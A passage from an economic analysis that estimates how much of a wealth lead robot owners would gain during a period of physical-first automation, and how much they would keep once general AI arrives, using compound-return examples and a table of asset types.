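### What a physical-first interval would add

If robots took over most physical work long before any AI was general, their owners would have more time to build a lead. Suppose robot owners earned 15% a year for 15 years, other investors earned 5%, and both reinvested everything. The robot owners' capital would grow about eightfold and the other investors' about twofold, leaving the robot owners with 3.9 times as much per dollar originally invested.

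However, much of this lead would consist of equipment designed for a world without general AI. General AI might design better robots, or let cheap ones do work that used to require an expensive special-purpose machine. If 80% of the robot owners' wealth was in machines and software that lost 90% of their value, the owners would keep 28% of it. Their lead would shrink from 3.9 times to about 1.1 times, assuming the other investors' assets kept their value.

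How much they lost would depend on what they owned:

| Asset bought during the interval | What general AI might do to its value |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose robots and their software | Reduce it quickly, because better designs make them obsolete |
| Computer chips | Raise it briefly if chips are scarce; chips that lose 30% of their value a year are worth only 17% of their price after five years |
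| Power plants and factory buildings | Raise it if the new machines can use them |
| Well-located land and mineral deposits | Raise it as industry expands, because nobody can make more of them |
| Ordinary houses | Change it little, and reduce it where people no longer need to live near jobs |

Owners might lose less than it seems when general AI makes their robots obsolete, because many of those robots would have worn out soon anyway. A warehouse robot with a five-year life can pay for itself before general AI arrives. Shareholders in robot companies could lose more, because share prices depend on profits expected decades ahead. If shares cost 20 times a company's yearly profit and general AI ended those profits after five years, shareholders would recover only a quarter of what they paid.

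The interval would also give other people more time to respond. Workers who still did office and research work could save their wages and buy shares, voters could raise taxes, and competitors attracted by the high returns could copy the robots. If this competition cut the return on robots from 15% to 8%, the lead after 15 years would be about 1.5 times instead of 3.9.

In the cognitive-first order, early owners would already hold assets that general AI uses, but their chips and models would lose value quickly. The scarce assets would be robots, factories and land, which other people might own. Early owners would have to exchange their chips and models for these during the 5 to 25 years before general-purpose robots became widespread, and the sellers could set prices that included much of the future profit.

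Whether physical work or general intelligence is automated first, a few well-informed owners could avoid the losses by selling their shares early and buying land or power plants. Early owners as a group could not, because each share they sold would need a buyer, who would then bear the loss.
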